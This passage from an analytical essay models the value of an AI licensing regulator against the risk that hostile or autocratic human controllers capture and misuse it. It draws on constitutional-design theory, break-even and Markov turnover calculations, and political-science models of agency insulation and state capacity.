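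Assuming the worst case is still useful when drafting an institution's rules. Brennan and Buchanan compare a constitution to a contract with a house-builder. The customer first checks the builder's reputation and hires nobody who seems likely to cheat. The lawyer then drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover that possibility. They treat whether a formal contract is worth its cost as a separate question. An AI regulator's designers can likewise read every clause of the bill as a hostile controller would and close the loopholes they find. But when they decide whether to create the regulator, they should use realistic odds that a hostile controller will take it over.

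Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, argues that every existing defence of the self-interest model fails, including the one from increasing costs. If so, designers are not justified in treating officials as purely self-interested. They still have reason to count expected harm, because that requires only that officials differ and that some do much more damage than others. This reasoning also applies to people the self-interest model leaves out, such as zealots who would sacrifice their own interests to destroy an enemy.

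### Whether rules for knaves create knaves

The argument so far assumes that the probability of a bad ruler doesn't depend on the rules the designers choose. The economist Bruno Frey argues in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997) that it does. Laws that treat everyone as a potential cheat convey distrust to citizens and politicians, and people who had acted from a sense of duty may stop, an effect economists call crowding out. Frey still wants a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, but he wants it also to convey trust and give citizens an active part in politics.

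Frey surveyed laboratory experiments and field studies and found strong evidence that outside incentives can weaken people's inner motivation, sometimes by enough to outweigh the incentive's direct effect. He also found cases of crowding in, where an intervention strengthened that motivation. The general finding therefore doesn't show that a particular safeguard will do harm.

Schmitt (2022), in *The problem of low expectations and the principled politician*, extends the objection from citizens to the people who enforce the rules. Schmitt argues that Buchanan has no account of a politician who must choose between self-interest and defending a good rule that everyone has already accepted. If people expect only self-interest from politicians, politicians' characters get worse and the constitution decays. This is a serious problem for written safeguards. A law may require an AI regulator to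 explain its refusals, but a legislator, judge or inspector has to insist on it, and doing so could end their career.

Defenders of strict constitutions reply that politics produces knaves under any constitution, because competition for office rewards opportunism. Loosening the rules would therefore not preserve the virtue that Frey wants to protect. Defenders also argue that constraints may improve conduct, since politicians who must work within firm limits have more opportunity to form good habits than those who face none. On this view, strict rules encourage virtue rather than eroding it as critics claim, so anyone who wants virtuous politicians should write rules for knaves.

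Neither side can settle the matter for every rule, because the answer depends on how much a safeguard limits a bad ruler and how much it raises the chance of getting one. Suppose harm is the square of a ruler's distortion, and without a safeguard there is a 10% chance of a ruler who distorts by 10. Expected harm is then 10. A safeguard that limits such a ruler to a distortion of 6 reduces the harm that ruler does from 100 to 36. If resentment of the rule raises the chance of a bad ruler to 20%, expected harm still falls, to 7.2. The safeguard backfires only if the chance rises above about 28%, so crowding out would have to nearly triple it. A weaker safeguard would backfire after a much smaller increase.

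A regulator's designers can also choose whom to distrust. A public testing institute depends on scientists who could earn more at an AI company and stay partly because they believe in the work. Constant surveillance might drive them out. Requiring the institute's director to put orders to staff in writing would restrain a hostile controller without implying that the scientists are dishonest.

### Precautions that carry their own risks

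The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule raises a different objection to worst-case design. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), he uses "precautionary constitutionalism" to describe writing constitutional rules mainly to prevent some feared abuse, such as dictatorship or the oppression of a minority. He argues that these precautions create risks too. A limit on government power may fail to stop a determined tyrant, expose the country to a different danger, or even cause the abuse it was meant to prevent. Vermeule wants designers to weigh the political risks on every side and choose the rules that best balance them. He applies this even to the principle that nobody should judge their own cause, because excluding everyone with a stake in a decision can exclude the people who know most about it.

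In the 1780s, many Americans feared that a standing army would become a tool of tyranny, and some wanted to ban one in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton replied in the *Federalist Papers* that the ban would leave the country unable to prepare for an attack. He added that the government would have to break the rule when danger came, and that each breach would weaken respect for more important rules.

Something similar can happen with AI, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Officials had no licensing statute, so they improvised the power, without the rights of appeal that a statute could have required. The case shows that abuse is possible even without a licensing body. A single case doesn't show that such a body would have been safer, since a hostile controller with a statute might have done more.

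Someone inclined to precaution can answer that tyranny is a special risk because an entrenched ruler can prevent later generations from correcting the mistake. This is a good reason to give entrenchment a very large harm score. But a catastrophe caused by an unregulated AI model might be equally permanent, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour one precaution over the other. How likely tyranny is is a separate question, and Vermeule and Eric Posner have argued that Americans' fears of it are exaggerated.

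### Brennan's second thoughts

Brennan and Buchanan note in their preface that Brennan wrote the first draft of the chapter on motives. He later came to doubt its method. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, Brennan (2000) calls it "unduly restrictive" to assume universal knavery. The Latin in the title refers to the old question of who will guard the guardians, which economists who study politics had often treated as fatal to any delegation of power. Brennan asks whether it is still fatal if some people are trustworthy and others are not.

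Brennan cites evidence that people differ in how trustworthy they are. In experiments, between a third and a half of subjects cooperated when they could have gained by exploiting others. Those subjects weren't competing for high office, so the figures may overstate how often politicians would cooperate. Brennan's argument partly allows for this by assuming that nobody can identify trustworthy people in advance, so the guardians are no better on average than anyone else.

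The argument uses a small game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player doesn't trust the second, both get 0. If the first player does, both get 2 when the second keeps a promise, but the first loses 1 and the second gets 3 when the second breaks it. Let *P* be the share of trustworthy people. Trusting a stranger is worth 2*P* − (1 − *P*) = 3*P* − 1 on average to the first player, so people trust one another only if *P* is above one third. Even then, cheats do better than honest people, so honesty may die out.

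Brennan then adds judges drawn at random from the same population. An honest judge makes a cheat pay the victim what was promised. A corrupt judge decides at random and takes an amount *X* from the victim and another sum from the cheat. A victim who expects to gain by it will go to court, which happens when

*P* > (2*X* − 3)/(2*X* + 3).

If corrupt judges take 3.5 from a victim, more than 40% of people must be trustworthy before even cheats keep their promises to avoid court. If the judges take 8.5, more than 70% must be. Nobody then sues, so corrupt judges have no chance to take anything. A right of appeal can help by limiting what corrupt judges take, since a judge who takes too much will provoke an appeal and lose the money.

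Under moderate assumptions about motives, therefore, the case for delegating power depends on how many people are trustworthy and how much the others can take. These assumptions don't justify distrusting every delegated power. Brennan sides with Hamilton, who borrowed the knave maxim from Hume as a young man but later wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that assuming universal corruption was nearly as great an error as assuming universal virtue.

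Brennan admits two weaknesses. The trustworthy people in the game resist every temptation, although a judge faces larger ones than a trader does. The judges also act only when a player calls on them, and someone has to enforce that limit. A board that hears developers' complaints would resemble Brennan's court, but a licensing body would not, because every developer must deal with it before releasing a model.

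The random draw also matters, because an appeal in Brennan's game protects people by giving them a second judge who may be honest when the first is corrupt. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might control both the official who refuses a licence and the one who hears the appeal. To provide the protection Brennan describes, a licensing law would have to send appeals to someone the president cannot remove, such as a federal judge.

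## Discounting an institution's benefits by its expected misuse

Counting bad rulers at their expected harm takes some algebra and a few estimates. The method compares a country that creates an institution with the same country if it never does. For each possible controller, an analyst estimates the benefit the institution would bring and subtracts its added harm, which is the harm that controller would do with the institution minus the harm the same controller would do without it. The institution's expected value is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the controller's probability:

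*V* = Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>*(*b<sub>c</sub>* − *m<sub>c</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of controller *c*, *b<sub>c</sub>* is the benefit under that controller, and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the added harm.

### The misuse discount and the break-even probability

The simplest case has two controllers. A hostile one runs the institution with probability *q*, and otherwise a faithful one does. Suppose the faithful controller produces a benefit *B* and does no added harm, while the hostile one produces no benefit and does added harm *M*. Then

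*V* = (1 − *q*)*B* − *qM*

Dividing by *B* gives the share of the hoped-for benefit that survives:

*V*/*B* = 1 − *q*(1 + *M*/*B*)

The misuse discount is the share of the benefit lost, *q*(1 + *M*/*B*). The *q* term is the benefit that a hostile controller fails to deliver, and the *qM*/*B* term is the damage that controller does. Someone who discounts an agency's benefits by 15% because they think it has a 15% chance of coming under hostile control has left out the damage.

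The break-even probability is the chance of a hostile controller at which *V* is zero. Solving for it gives

*q*\* = *B*/(*B* + *M*)

The misuse discount equals *q*/*q*\*, where *q* is the chance of a hostile controller and *q*\* is the break-even probability. If *q* is half of *q*\*, the institution loses half its benefit. If *q* is above *q*\*, the country would do better without the institution.

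As a hypothetical example, suppose a body that licenses frontier models has a benefit *B* of 100, a harm from misuse *M* of 400 and a probability of misuse *q* of 15%. Its expected value is 85 − 60 = 25, so the risk of misuse removes three quarters of the benefit even though the body has an 85% chance of working as its founders intended. The break-even probability is 20%, so underestimating *q* by five percentage points would remove the rest.

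Now suppose the hostile controller could do three quarters of that harm without the licensing body, perhaps by threatening companies' government contracts. The controller behaves just as badly, but the licensing body adds only 100 to the harm. The expected value rises to 85 − 15 = 70, and the break-even probability rises to 50%.

The analyst therefore has to estimate realistically what would happen without the institution. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed that officials can act without a licensing statute, so an analyst who assumes that a hostile government would be powerless without a licensing body will overestimate *M*. An analyst can overestimate *B* just as easily, because developers would do some safety testing anyway, and only the improvement on that testing counts as a benefit of the body.

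US regulators already use a version of this calculation. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes break-even analysis as working out how large a regulation's benefits would have to be to justify it. Circular A-4, a White House guidance document, directs agencies to do this when they cannot put a monetary value on effects that are likely to be important. The White House budget office issued a new version of the circular in 2023 but went back to the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

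Sunstein, who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a property company that doesn't know how much rent it could charge for some apartments. It knows that the investment will pay off at anything above $800 a month and that worse apartments nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead. Likewise, people deciding on a licensing body don't need a precise value for *q* if they can agree that it is well below, or well above, the break-even probability.

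The two-controller formula omits any benefit that a hostile controller may still deliver. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026), which models governments that use AI in their own administration, counts routine benefits in full regardless of who holds office. On that assumption, the licensing body would be worth *B* − *qM*, or 40 rather than 25. The assumption suits an agency that processes benefit claims better than one whose whole value lies in making honest decisions about dangerous models.

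Indifferent controllers are missing too. In the earlier grid, the licensing body facing one dominant developer scored 8, −3 and −9 under faithful, indifferent and hostile controllers. If their probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, the expected score is 4.8 − 0.75 − 1.35 = 2.7. An analyst who counted the indifferent controller as faithful would get 5.45, about twice as much.

### Which input matters most

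Whether *V* is positive depends only on *q* and on the ratio of *M* to *B*. People can therefore decide whether an institution is worth having without agreeing on the monetary value of its benefits. They only need to estimate *q* and how large the harm from misuse would be relative to the benefit from proper use.

| Added harm compared with benefit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
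| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

If the estimates are all about equally accurate, none of them matters much more than the others. In the example where *V* is 25, raising *B* by a tenth of its value adds 8.5 to *V*, raising *q* by a tenth of its value subtracts 7.5, and raising *M* by a tenth of its value subtracts 6.

But the estimates are rarely equally accurate. Added harm is usually the one to check first. It is the difference between two things nobody has observed, and an analyst can easily list everything a bad ruler might do with an institution but forget to subtract what the ruler could do without it. Correcting that mistake in the example cut *M* from 400 to 100 and added 45 to the expected value. The analyst would have to cut *q* from 15% to 6% to gain as much by changing *q* alone.

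### When control changes hands

A single value of *q* poorly describes an institution that lasts for decades, because control may pass back and forth between faithful and hostile controllers. A Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state, is a simple way to represent this. Suppose that in each term a faithful controller has a 10% chance of being replaced by a hostile one, and a hostile controller has a 30% chance of being replaced by a faithful one.

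In the long run, the institution must switch from faithful to hostile control as often as it switches back. If *h* is the share of terms under hostile control, then 0.10(1 − *h*) = 0.30*h*, so *h* is 25%. The average durations give the same share, since faithful control lasts ten terms on average and hostile control about three and a third.

*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) applied the same method to whole countries, using ratings of 193 political systems between 1800 and 2018. If the historical rates of change continued, 46% of countries would eventually be full democracies and 28% would be autocracies. Individual countries would still change, but these shares would remain stable.

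Klimm calls it a drastic simplification to assume that only a country's current state matters, though a statistical test favoured that assumption over models with a longer memory. The assumption may be less suitable for an agency. If a hostile controller replaces more of the staff every term, the agency becomes harder to recover, so the 30% chance of recovery would fall over time and the long-run hostile share would be above 25%.

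The founders choose the first controller, so the hostile share starts at zero and takes several terms to approach 25%. The table below uses the earlier figures of 100 for the benefit and 400 for the added harm, but counts them per term.

| Term | Chance of a hostile controller | Expected value in that term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 50 |
| 3 | 16% | 20 |
| 4 | 19.6% | 2 |
| 5 | 21.8% | −9 |
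| Long run | 25% | −25 |

The licensing body is expected to do harm in every term after the fourth, even though the risk of a hostile takeover is 10% per term and the break-even probability is 20%. An analyst who knew only the per-term risk might compare those two figures and approve the body. The early gains keep the running total positive until the thirteenth term, about half a century if terms last four years.

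### Rulers who never leave

An authoritarian successor may have no realistic chance of losing power. In that case, the chance of hostile control rises with each term. If such a ruler has a 5% chance of taking power in each term, the chance of avoiding one for ten terms is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the chance of hostile control by the tenth term is about 40%.

The 5% is only illustrative. For comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly over 250 four-year terms, that is about 0.02% per term, although a lasting takeover of one country is surely more likely than one of the whole world. Caplan also argued that people who turn to a world government for protection from catastrophes could be preparing the way for a totalitarian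 one.

That argument also applies to smaller institutions, because a ruler can use licences to weaken the opposition. Suppose the licensing body raises the chance of an authoritarian takeover from 5% to 6% per term. By the tenth term, the chance of hostile control is 1 − 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or about 46% instead of 40%.

Six percentage points may not sound like much, but they can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If an authoritarian would have taken power anyway, the licensing body is responsible only for the added harm. If the authoritarian takes power because of the licensing body, it is responsible for everything that ruler does, including what the ruler does with the police, the courts and the army. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of hostile control without the institution, *q*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it, and *W* the harm the ruler would do without using the institution.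 The formula becomes

*V* = (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*B* − *q*<sub>1</sub>*M* − (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*W*

The ruler in the earlier example does 400 of harm with the licensing body and could do 300 of it without, so *M* is 100 and *W* is 300. *B* is also 100. In the tenth term alone, the body's value is 60 − 40 = 20 if it has no effect on who takes power. If it raises the chance that this ruler is in power from 40% to 46%, its value is 54 − 46 − 18 = −10.

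A figure of 300 for *W* is probably far too low, because it includes only the kinds of harm that a licensing body could also do. If the ruler's other abuses bring *W* to 3,000, the body's value falls to −172. The body would then be harmful even if it raised the takeover risk only from 5% to 5.1% per term, a change too small to measure.

An institution might also make a takeover less likely, in which case the last term of the formula becomes a benefit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. It acknowledges that an authoritarian could abuse these measures, but argues that the risk of authoritarianism is far greater without them, because whoever managed to build and control a superintelligence might gain enormous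 power.

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, reaches the opposite conclusion about strict controls on computing power. The author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, points out that officials can control uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so strict control of them would intrude on people's privacy and freedom much more widely, and whoever ran it would have great power. The author thinks the risks created by such controls are probably significantly greater than the risks they would prevent, especially while democracy is weakening.

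Part of this disagreement is about whether *q*<sub>1</sub> is above or below *q*<sub>0</sub>, and neither side has measured the difference. The supporters' argument works only if, without the treaty, a company or government would build a superintelligence that it could control. If nobody could control one, the treaty might still prevent a disaster, but that would be part of *B* and not a reduction in the risk of tyranny. The argument is also harder to apply to an ordinary licensing body, which might be too weak to prevent a seizure of power through AI but strong enough to help a ruler punish opponents.

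### Early benefits and late misuse

An institution is most trustworthy when it is new, because its founders control the first appointment. If the most dangerous models also arrive early, most of its benefits may come before most of its misuse. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, takes advantage of this. In the turnover example, closing the licensing body after four terms would secure an expected 172 and avoid later losses.

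The same clause would be a mistake if the benefits came later. Suppose more capable models raise the benefit from 100 to 300 per term from the fifth term onwards, while the added harm stays at 400. Even at the long-run hostile share of 25%, the body would be worth 225 − 100 = 125 per term, and the sunset clause would forgo that. Lawmakers could renew the body if they saw the danger growing. But a deadlocked legislature might let a good agency lapse, and a legislature loyal to a hostile president might renew a bad one. A ruler who has become impossible to remove can change the law, so a sunset clause helps only if the powers expire before that ruler arrives.

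*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should develop the capacity to govern AI now, because that capacity takes a long time to build and waiting for more certainty may leave too little time to prepare. This is a good reason to begin early, but the long lead time also means that an agency may have dangerous powers before it has useful skills.

Suppose the licensing body has its full legal powers from the start but produces no benefit during its first two terms, while it hires and trains its staff. Its expected value over four terms is then 0 − 40 + 20 + 2 = −18, compared with 172 if it were effective immediately. If lawmakers had the body build its staff first and granted the powers only at the start of the third term, its expected value would be 22. This assumes that a hostile controller could do little harm with the staff alone and that lawmakers would grant the powers on time.

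### Permanent losses

A ruler who never leaves does harm in every future term, and the total has no limit unless later terms count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the added harm is 400 per term, forever. The total is 4,000 if each term counts for 10% less than the one before, and 40,000 if each counts for 1% less. The choice between these rates changes the total tenfold, and that choice depends on how much people think the distant future matters.

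*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats harm that lasts forever as infinite. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite gain, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops being useful. The break-even probability, *B*/(*B* + *M*), shrinks towards zero as the harm *M* grows. On this view, a country should reject any institution that adds even a slight chance of permanent tyranny.

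But human extinction would be permanent too, and a licensing body might prevent it. If both losses are infinite, the formula subtracts one infinity from another and gives no answer.

Comparing the two permanent losses avoids this problem. Suppose the licensing body would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by half a point. Leaving aside its smaller effects, the body is worth having if permanent tyranny is less than four times as bad as extinction. Many people would think tyranny is less bad than extinction, since its victims would at least be alive. But thedavidsj thinks permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering. Someone who agrees might still support the body if they think tyranny is less than four times as bad.

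### Why a single number is not enough

Government analysts often need numbers that nobody knows precisely. Sunstein notes that in 2010 the US government estimated the damage from carbon emissions at about $23, but published a range from $6 to $66 with it. For break-even analysis, Sunstein recommends finding an upper or lower bound where possible. If there isn't one, analysts should say what information is missing and under what conditions the policy would be worth its costs.

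Farber (2014), replying to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk will do much better at setting limits on it. Groups tend to dismiss evidence against the view they already hold, and a long period without an accident can persuade them that a small risk is no risk. People could easily make the same mistake about an AI regulator. If its first three controllers are faithful, they may take that as proof of good design, even though such a run would be common under the turnover rates above.

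Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even level. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the added harm from misuse would be 100, and a 10% chance that it would be 5,000. With a benefit of 100 and a 15% chance of a hostile controller, the body breaks even if the added harm is about 567. The harm is very likely to be below that, but it averages 590, so the expected value is −3.5.

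Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put the benefit of a licensing body at 100. The optimist expects a 5% chance of a hostile controller and an added harm of 100, while the pessimist expects a 25% chance and an added harm of 700. A committee that averaged their estimates would use 15% and 400 and report the same expected value of 25 as in the original example.

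| | Chance of a hostile controller | Added harm | Expected value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| Pessimist | 25% | 700 | −100 | 12.5% |
| Average of their estimates | 15% | 400 | 25 | 20% |

Neither of them believes the body is worth close to 25, and their own conclusions average −5. The committee's method goes wrong because the person who thinks misuse is likely also thinks it would be severe, and averaging each estimate separately ignores that connection.

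The full table is more useful to the committee than the single figure. The optimist's estimate of the risk would have to rise tenfold to reach the break-even probability, so small corrections won't change the optimist's mind. The pessimist could support the body after accepting either of the optimist's estimates, since the body's value would be 60 with the lower risk and 50 with the lower harm. The two could therefore start with whichever estimate is easier to check.

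## Formal models of institutions that political rivals inherit

The calculations so far assume an institution's design is fixed. But lawmakers who expect a rival to take over an agency may design it differently, or build less of it. Political scientists and economists have modelled these choices for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### Moe's political uncertainty

The political scientist Terry Moe's influential account, given in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, and in later papers, starts from political uncertainty, the knowledge that whoever holds public authority today may lose it tomorrow. Moe wrote that an interest group strong enough to create an agency "does not own what it creates" (quoted in de Figueiredo (2001), *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*). If the group's opponents win power, they will have the legal right to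 undermine the agency.

The group therefore insulates the agency in advance. It can write a detailed statute that fixes the agency's mandate and procedures, hire professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limit political oversight, put the agency in a friendly department, or give the courts a larger role. These measures make it harder for rivals to redirect the agency, but also harder for its friends to run it well. Moe concluded that groups choose structures they would never choose "on technical grounds alone".

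Insulation works only if rivals cannot easily repeal it. Moe and Caldwell argued that it suits the United States, where a bill can fail at many points, so a law that does pass tends to last. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can easily repeal its predecessor's safeguards. By this reasoning, British lawmakers would find it harder than American ones to protect an AI regulator from its later controllers. Still, American agencies aren't permanent. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when its functions moved into the State Department, as Lewis notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). *Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed most regulators' protection from dismissal, though most of the measures on Moe's list remain.

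### When weak and strong groups insulate their policies

De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats uncertainty as either present or absent, even though some groups are much more likely to lose power than others. Moe's main examples were environmentalists and consumer advocates, who rarely held power and so had good reason to protect whatever they won. A group that usually wins might choose not to protect its gains in this way.

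In de Figueiredo's model, two groups compete for power forever. In each period, one group wins with probability γ and the other with probability 1 − γ. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A group's payoff is 1 if only its own programme is in place, 0 if only its rival's is, and β, a number between 0 and 1, if both are. Each group values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now.

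Suppose that each group leaves the other's programme alone until the other breaks the truce, then retaliates forever. A group in power can keep the truce and get β in every period. If it breaks the truce, it gets 1 now, but later it gets 1 only in the periods it wins. It will keep the truce if

β ≥ 1 − *d* + *d*γ

The group that wins more often is more tempted to break the truce, because it has less retaliation to fear. With *d* at 0.9, the truce holds in an evenly matched contest if β is at least 0.55, but if one group wins 90% of the time, β must be at least 0.91. Rivals can therefore leave each other's agencies alone more easily when elections are close, the opposite of what one would expect from Moe's argument.

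De Figueiredo attributes this to uncertainty, but a comparison in the paper's footnotes suggests that the even balance of power matters more. If the two groups took turns in office on a fixed schedule, with no uncertainty, the truce would hold at a slightly lower β of about 0.53.

In a second version of the model, a group can insulate its programme when it first takes office. The programme then survives forever, but delivers only a fraction α of its normal value. If *d* is 0.9 and the rival has already insulated its own programme, a group that expects to win 10% of the time would give up as much as 81% of its programme's value to protect it. The maximum falls to 45% for a group with even odds and 9% for one that expects to win 90% of the time.

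De Figueiredo therefore predicts that when one group is much weaker, only that group will insulate its agencies. Those agencies will then perform worse than the stronger group's, which may make the weaker group look unfit to govern. When the groups are evenly matched, both will insulate if doing so reduces performance only a little, and neither will if it reduces performance a lot.

Early American radio regulation illustrates the strong group's choice. Broadcasters dominated the coalition behind the 1927 and 1934 laws that created the Federal Radio Commission and its successor, the FCC, and they had little reason to fear losing influence. Congress gave both commissions wide discretion to act in the "public interest" and limited the courts' power to review their decisions. The FCC's policy now changes with the administration, as the net neutrality rules have. A confident coalition of AI developers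 and officials might likewise create a licensing body with broad powers and few protections, which would suit a hostile group that later gained control of it.

De Figueiredo's other example is tariffs. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in 5. Republicans usually raised tariffs and Democrats cut them, until the Democrats gave the president much of the power over tariffs in 1934 to make their cuts last. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and Republicans broke the tariff pattern by cutting tariffs in 1909.

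De Figueiredo's disagreement with Moe is partly about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo defines it as greatest when each side has a 50% chance of winning, but accepts that Moe's prediction holds if it means a high chance of losing. According to the abstract of *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with US state legislators, political scientists still disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty and insulation.

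The model also leaves out misuse. The worst a rival can do is overturn the programme, which leaves its creators with a payoff of 0, the same as if they had built nothing. If the rival could use the programme against them, their payoff would be negative. Insulation would then be worth more if it prevented misuse, but much less if it only prevented repeal, because it would preserve a programme that the rival could use against them.

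### Expected turnover and investment in the state

Lawmakers who fear their successors may also build less state capacity. Besley and Persson (2009) model this choice over two periods in *The Origins of State Capacity*. The group in power can invest in fiscal capacity, such as a tax office that makes income harder to hide, and in legal capacity, such as courts that enforce private contracts. It may lose power to the other group in the second period. Whoever governs then spends tax revenue either on something everyone needs, such as defence in a war, or on payments to its own supporters.

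In simplified form, an extra unit of future tax revenue is worth this much to the group in power:

*gv* + (1 − *g*)(*k* − *t*)*b*

Here *g* is the chance that the revenue will go to a common need, *v* is the revenue's value if it does, *k* is the group's chance of keeping power, and *t* is roughly the group's share of the tax bill. The last term, *b*, measures how far rulers favour their own supporters. It is small where constraints on incumbents, such as minority protections, force them to consider outsiders.

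Suppose a group pays half of all taxes and has a 30% chance of keeping power, *b* is 1, and nobody expects a common need. The extra revenue is then worth −0.2 to the group, which won't invest in fiscal capacity because its rivals would probably use that capacity to take its money. A 10% chance of a war in which the revenue would be worth 2 raises the value to 0.02, just enough to justify investing. If constraints on rulers also reduced *b* to 0.2, the value would be about 0.16.

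Besley and Persson thus predict that expected turnover discourages investment in fiscal capacity, especially where rulers face few constraints. In a country with high turnover, weak constraints and no pressing common need, both groups may invest nothing. Constraints on rulers encourage investment, provided each group's share of power roughly matches its shares of the population and of wealth.

Besley and Persson give the example of England, where taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income while the Whigs dominated Parliament between 1715 and 1759. They also find that countries with a history of external wars and of parliamentary democracy tend to have greater state capacity, but they don't claim that either causes it.

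An AI licensing body that everyone expects to prevent disasters would resemble the army in this model, so even incumbents who fear losing power might fund it. A body that mainly decides which companies prosper would resemble payments to supporters. But heavy investment in an institution doesn't show that it is good for the country. In the model, a group confident of keeping power may build more capacity than the public needs in order to take more from everyone else. Besley and Persson also assume that governments take property only through taxes, which leaves out much of what people fear from a hostile regulator.

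### Peterson's model of AI-assisted government

In Moe's account, lawmakers write detailed procedures to restrain their successors. Peterson argues that such procedures can also help a successor, and that governments that use AI in administration are especially likely to create them. Language models are unpredictable, so officials can defend AI-assisted decisions in court only if they check those decisions against stable criteria and keep records. A later government inherits the criteria and can learn which decisions meet them.

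The model has three stages. The government starts with a set of safeguards that change slowly. Under pressure to modernise, it then chooses how widely to use AI-assisted review and how strictly to standardise it. Finally, a successor takes over, who may be autocratic. The government in the middle stage makes the choices that maximise

*U* = λ*G*(*x*, *s*) − *C*(*x*, *s*) − δΩ*F*(*x*, *s*, *r*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
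|---|---|
| *x* | Scale: the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review |
| *s* | Codification: how standardised and repeatable the review is, from 0 to 1 |
| *r* | Safeguards: limits on politicians' access to the review process, separation of review from the execution of policy, and fast remedies |
| λ | Modernisation pressure: the value of extra administrative capacity |
| *G* | The public value of the system in ordinary government |
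| *C* | The cost of building and running the system |
| δ | The probability that the successor is autocratic |
| Ω | The loss if democracy fails |
| *F* | The probability that democracy fails under an autocratic successor |

Peterson uses "democratic failure" to mean that courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does, even if elections continue. An autocrat can cause it by openly breaking the law, which succeeds with probability *F*<sub>0</sub>, or by taking a series of actions that pass review but gradually weaken the checks on executive power. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass review and actions that trigger a challenge the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to whether an AI system shares human goals.

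In the simplest version,

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>0</sub>)*e*<sup>−μ</sup>, where μ = μ<sub>0</sub> + η*xs*

Here μ is the average number of damaging actions that pass review and last long enough to matter, so *e*<sup>−μ</sup> is the chance that there are none. μ<sub>0</sub> is the part of μ that the autocrat could achieve without the AI system. The rest depends on scale multiplied by codification, because a larger system gives the autocrat more decisions to try, and a more standardised one makes the lessons of one attempt more useful in the next. Better safeguards lower both μ<sub>0</sub> and η.

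### The critical scale

Suppose people decide that they will tolerate a chance of at most *p* that an autocrat succeeds by staying within the rules. Rearranging the formula for μ gives the largest scale that keeps the chance below that level:

*x*\* = (−ln(1 − *p*) − μ<sub>0</sub>)/(η*s*)

With invented values of 0.1 for μ<sub>0</sub>, 2 for η and 0.8 for codification, the chance of success reaches 50% when about 37% of official decisions go through the system. Safeguards that halved η would raise this critical scale to 74%.

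Peterson writes that the danger rises sharply as the system grows, but the formula has no sudden jump at the critical scale. That scale depends on how much risk people choose to tolerate. If codification stays fixed, each expansion adds less risk than the one before. Risk can accelerate when codification rises along with scale, which Peterson expects because human reviewers are scarce. If reviewers can check 10% of all official decisions, they can check 20% of the AI system's cases when it handles half of all decisions, but only 10% when it handles all of them, and fixed rules have to settle the rest.

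### When more codification raises the risk

Codification makes open lawbreaking easier to detect but also makes the review process easier to learn. Peterson assumes the first effect weakens as codification increases, since early rules stop the most blatant abuses and later ones mostly add paperwork. The table shows an invented example in which half of decisions go through the system, μ<sub>0</sub> and η are as before, and open abuse would succeed 80% of the time without codification.

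| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Democracy fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 1% | 67% | 67% |

Total risk is lowest when codification is about 0.35, and codifying more than that increases it. Full codification is still safer than none in this example, so the result doesn't support abandoning written procedures. If only 2% of decisions went through the system, there would be no turning point, and more codification would always reduce risk.

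The turning point arises because reforms often combine two changes that have opposite effects in the model. Auditability, meaning records that help outsiders detect and challenge abuse, always lowers the risk. Standardisation, which makes approval more predictable for insiders, always raises it. Moe's advice to write detailed procedures therefore has a limit. Requiring officials to record their reasons restrains a hostile controller, but specifying exactly what will be approved may help one.

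Clear rules can also reduce the number of ambiguous cases that an autocrat could exploit. Peterson accepts that the turning point disappears if the rules reduce that number fast enough. The model's warning therefore applies best to disagreements about values or constitutional principles that no rulebook can settle, and less well to a narrow technical test with an agreed pass mark.

### Why governments don't fully undo expansions

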